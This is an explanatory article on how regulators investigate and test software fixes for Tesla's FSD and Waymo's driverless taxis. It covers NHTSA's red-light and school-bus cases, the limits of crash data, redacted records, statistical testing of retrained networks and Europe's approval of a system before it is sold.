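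In February, NHTSA gave Tesla until March 9 to convert vehicle logs and video into readable files. In early March, NHTSA extended the deadline for records of tests and software changes to April 13. NHTSA and Tesla agreed that these records would cover only FSD (Supervised), which leaves out changes Tesla made while it sold the software as Beta. Later in March, NHTSA let Tesla provide the crash timelines in stages, with the last narratives due April 17. If the agreed data did not exist, Tesla would write a detailed account instead.

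The last deadline in these memos is April 17, and no upgrade, recall or closure was publicly known by mid-November 2026. NHTSA may still have been investigating. It opened its investigation of FSD in poor visibility in October 2024 and took 17 months to upgrade it to an engineering analysis. At the same pace, PE25012 would reach that stage in March 2027.

### What complaints and crash reports can show

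Complaints can reveal failures that nobody at the company or the agency had thought to test, but they are much less useful for estimating how often those failures happen. Drivers are more likely to write to NHTSA after a frightening lane change than after a slow roll through an empty crossing, and news coverage can prompt more people to write. The 18 complaints about red lights and 18 about oncoming lanes therefore don't show that FSD makes these two mistakes equally often.

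Crash reports leave out every violation that ended harmlessly, and they can arrive late. Neowin's *NHTSA opens fresh investigation into Tesla over handling of Autopilot and FSD crash data* describes a separate inquiry into Tesla reports that reached the agency "several months or more" after the crash. The deadline is one or five days after the company learns of the crash. Late reports can make a repair look more successful than it was. If half the crashes after an update are still missing from the data, the crash rate will appear to have halved even if the update did nothing.

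Knowing that a driver-assistance system was on isn't enough to establish what caused a crash. In Texas, a Tesla Model 3 crashed into a family's home and killed a 76-year-old woman. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, found that the driver had fully pressed the accelerator and overridden Autopilot, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*.

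Sometimes investigators don't even know whether the system was on. In October 2026, a Tesla drove through a freeway closure in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD on. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* notes that investigators had not independently confirmed this, and that the car's logs could show what the system was doing.

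Public records may also fail to distinguish FSD from Autopilot, Tesla's simpler system. In *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, Hill and Parkinson (2026) could identify the system in those crashes only as one or the other. The distinction matters for a fatal crash at a stop sign in Buena Vista, New Jersey, which Electrek reported in September 2026. Basic Autopilot keeps a car in its lane at a set speed and doesn't stop for signs, while FSD is supposed to. The car may therefore have worked as designed while the driver failed to stop it, if Autopilot was on, but if FSD was on, the software may have failed to detect the sign or detected it and not stopped. Without a log of which system was on and what the driver did with the pedals, an evaluator shouldn't count the crash as an FSD failure.

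Outsiders rarely see such logs. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* reports that nearly all of the 55 documents on NHTSA's page for the visibility investigation were completely redacted or contained Tesla's redaction requests. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that one answer has no public version because Tesla claimed confidentiality for all of it.

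Casey Blaine, writing for Tesla in that investigation, asked for confidentiality "in perpetuity", partly because vehicle identification numbers and onboard videos could identify people. That is a good reason to withhold the videos, but it doesn't apply to software version numbers or monthly totals, which would let outsiders check whether failures became rarer after an update.

### Repairing the software and testing the repair

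A maker can remove a coded function completely, as Tesla did in recall 22V-037. A tester can then recreate the conditions that used to trigger it and check that the car stops. If the function was the only cause of the rolling stops, a few test runs with full stops and the correct software version number are fairly strong evidence that the fix worked.

Retraining a network does not remove a separate function, so the tester has to show that the behaviour has become rarer. Suppose a car used to run the light at one intersection on one pass in ten. Without any repair, it would still have a 35 per cent chance of making ten clean passes in a row (0.9^10 ≈ 0.35). The tester would need 29 clean passes in a row to bring that chance below 5 per cent. Each pass should repeat the conditions that caused the earlier failures, such as the lane and signal phase.

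Even 29 passes in Joppa without an error would show only that the car now handles that intersection. If Tesla corrected a map entry there, the car could still fail at another intersection with the same layout. The tester should therefore add similar intersections that the engineers did not use to develop the repair. The test should also check that the car still starts promptly on green, because a network trained to be more cautious at red lights may become slow to start at green ones.

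Regulators can also consider whether a fix would have prevented past incidents. According to CBT News, Tesla's update might have prevented only three of the nine crashes under review in the visibility investigation. Nine crashes are too few for a precise estimate, but the result suggests that the update left much of the problem unsolved. Even a better result would need to be treated with caution, because engineers can tune an update to known crashes without improving the car's driving in other situations.

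A regulator can't test a remedy as vague as the one in recall 23V-085. A testable remedy would state a maximum failure rate, the conditions in which that rate applies and the number of intersection approaches used to measure it.

### Waymo's school-bus fix

US drivers must generally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove on too early.

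Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software included a courtesy feature that kept the car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The feature had existed for some time without causing this problem, until a release dated August 20 changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior. The software could then wrongly treat a car waiting for a school bus as being in the way and drive it on to clear the road.

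Testing the courtesy feature and the new predictions separately might not have revealed a problem, because the failure came from the combination of the two. The fix changed the car's priorities so that it no longer put getting out of the way above waiting for the bus.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Waymo deploys the new release widely |
| September 22 | First known incident: a car slows to 5 mph, then passes before the stop arm retracts |
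| October | Engineers investigate a rise in such incidents and find the cause |
| October 30 | Waymo decides to release a fix outside its normal schedule |
| November 5–17 | Waymo updates all affected cars |
| December 10 | Waymo files the recall, which covers 3,067 cars |

Waymo updated its whole fleet 56 days after the first known incident. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions, but NHTSA told the company that breaking school-bus laws might increase the risk of a crash. The cars had no driver supervising them, so the agency did not have to ask whether someone could have intervened.

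Violations continued after the update. According to The Robot Report, the Austin school district said five incidents happened after Waymo had assured the district that software updates would solve the problem. The NTSB began investigating incidents in Austin, including two on January 12 and 14, 2026.

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall's remedy was adequate. It covers 2,895 cars. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency's finding that "a majority of incidents occurred after" the remedy date. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that the agency did not disclose the total.

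Without the total, it is hard to tell how much the fix helped. The faulty release was in wide use for only about nine weeks before Waymo finished the update, while the period afterwards could be much longer. When NHTSA opened its first investigation in October 2025, it estimated that Waymo's cars drove about two million miles a week, which would be 18 million miles in nine weeks. If the cars had 20 incidents in that time and 30 in the next 80 million miles, most incidents would have come after the fix, even though the rate fell from 1.1 to 0.4 per million miles. With 90 later incidents, the rate would be about the same as before. Miles are also a poor measure of how often the cars meet stopped school buses, which are common on school mornings and rare in July.

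The later incidents may also have a different cause. If a car stopped properly and then drove on while the stop arm was out, it may still have had the original fault. A car that never slowed may have failed to detect the lights, in which case the hotfix would have corrected the original fault but cars would still be passing school buses. NHTSA said it would investigate the causes of the later incidents and assess the remedy.

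Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. The lack of citations is encouraging but weak evidence, because the period includes the summer holidays and a violation leads to a citation only if someone records it. Monthly counts of how many stopped school buses the cars encountered and how many they passed unlawfully would be much stronger evidence.

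### Petitions, notices and approval before sale

Members of the public can ask NHTSA to investigate a possible defect. On September 23, 2026, the agency received a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. The robotaxis are driverless taxis, not customers' cars with FSD. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*, reported that the agency put the fleet at about 1,000 vehicles.

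The petitioner supplied three videos. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists four incidents, apparently the petition and the three videos, with no crashes or injuries. To confirm a violation from a video, an investigator needs the car's speed and proof that the lower limit was in force, since many school zones lower the limit only at certain hours or when lights flash.

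NHTSA has 120 days to grant or deny the petition, until about January 21, 2027, according to UA.News' *NHTSA considers petition over alleged Tesla robotaxi speeding near schools*. Granting it would only open an investigation, but that investigation could begin before anyone gets hurt. According to NHTSA, its school-zone investigation of Waymo, which also covers compliance with speed limits, began after a Waymo car struck a child near a school.

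California responds more directly to individual violations. Since July 2026, police there have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance to the company behind a driverless car that breaks traffic law. An officer doesn't have to show a defect or wait for a crash. Each notice gives a date and place that investigators can match with the car's logs. But police see only a small share of violations, so the number of notices doesn't show how often the cars break the law. The notices also don't apply to FSD in customers' cars, where the driver gets the ticket.

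| Action | What starts it | Covers FSD in customers' cars? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHTSA investigation | Complaints, crash reports or news coverage | Yes | Can take years, with much of the evidence confidential |
| Petition to NHTSA | A request from the public | Yes | NHTSA may deny it |
| California notice of noncompliance | A violation that police find | No, only driverless cars | Misses violations that police don't see |
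| European approval | The maker's application | Yes | Relies on tests of a limited number of places and versions |

In Europe, a company must get approval before it sells a system like FSD. The Dutch authority, RDW, approved FSD in April 2026 under an EU procedure for technology that existing rules don't fit. Such an approval is provisional and at first applies only in the country that grants it. Other countries can accept it for their own roads while the EU decides whether to authorise the system more widely. Governments vote on that wider authorisation, and the Swedish Transport Administration urged them to oppose it until Tesla removed FSD's ability to speed.

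An authority that approves cars before sale can demand such a change without first proving that speeding has caused crashes. The maker also must provide evidence at the start, whereas NHTSA spent months obtaining it from Tesla. But approval doesn't guarantee lawful driving, and stop signs were among the weak points in Tesla's own European tests.

If Tesla retrains the network after RDW's tests, a result from the earlier version may no longer hold, so RDW has to decide which updates need new tests. Waymo's school-bus failure arose this way, when a change in one part of the software disrupted another. For stop signs, a practical minimum would be to repeat the test drives up to the same signs with every new driving network, including the signs where the previous version did worst.
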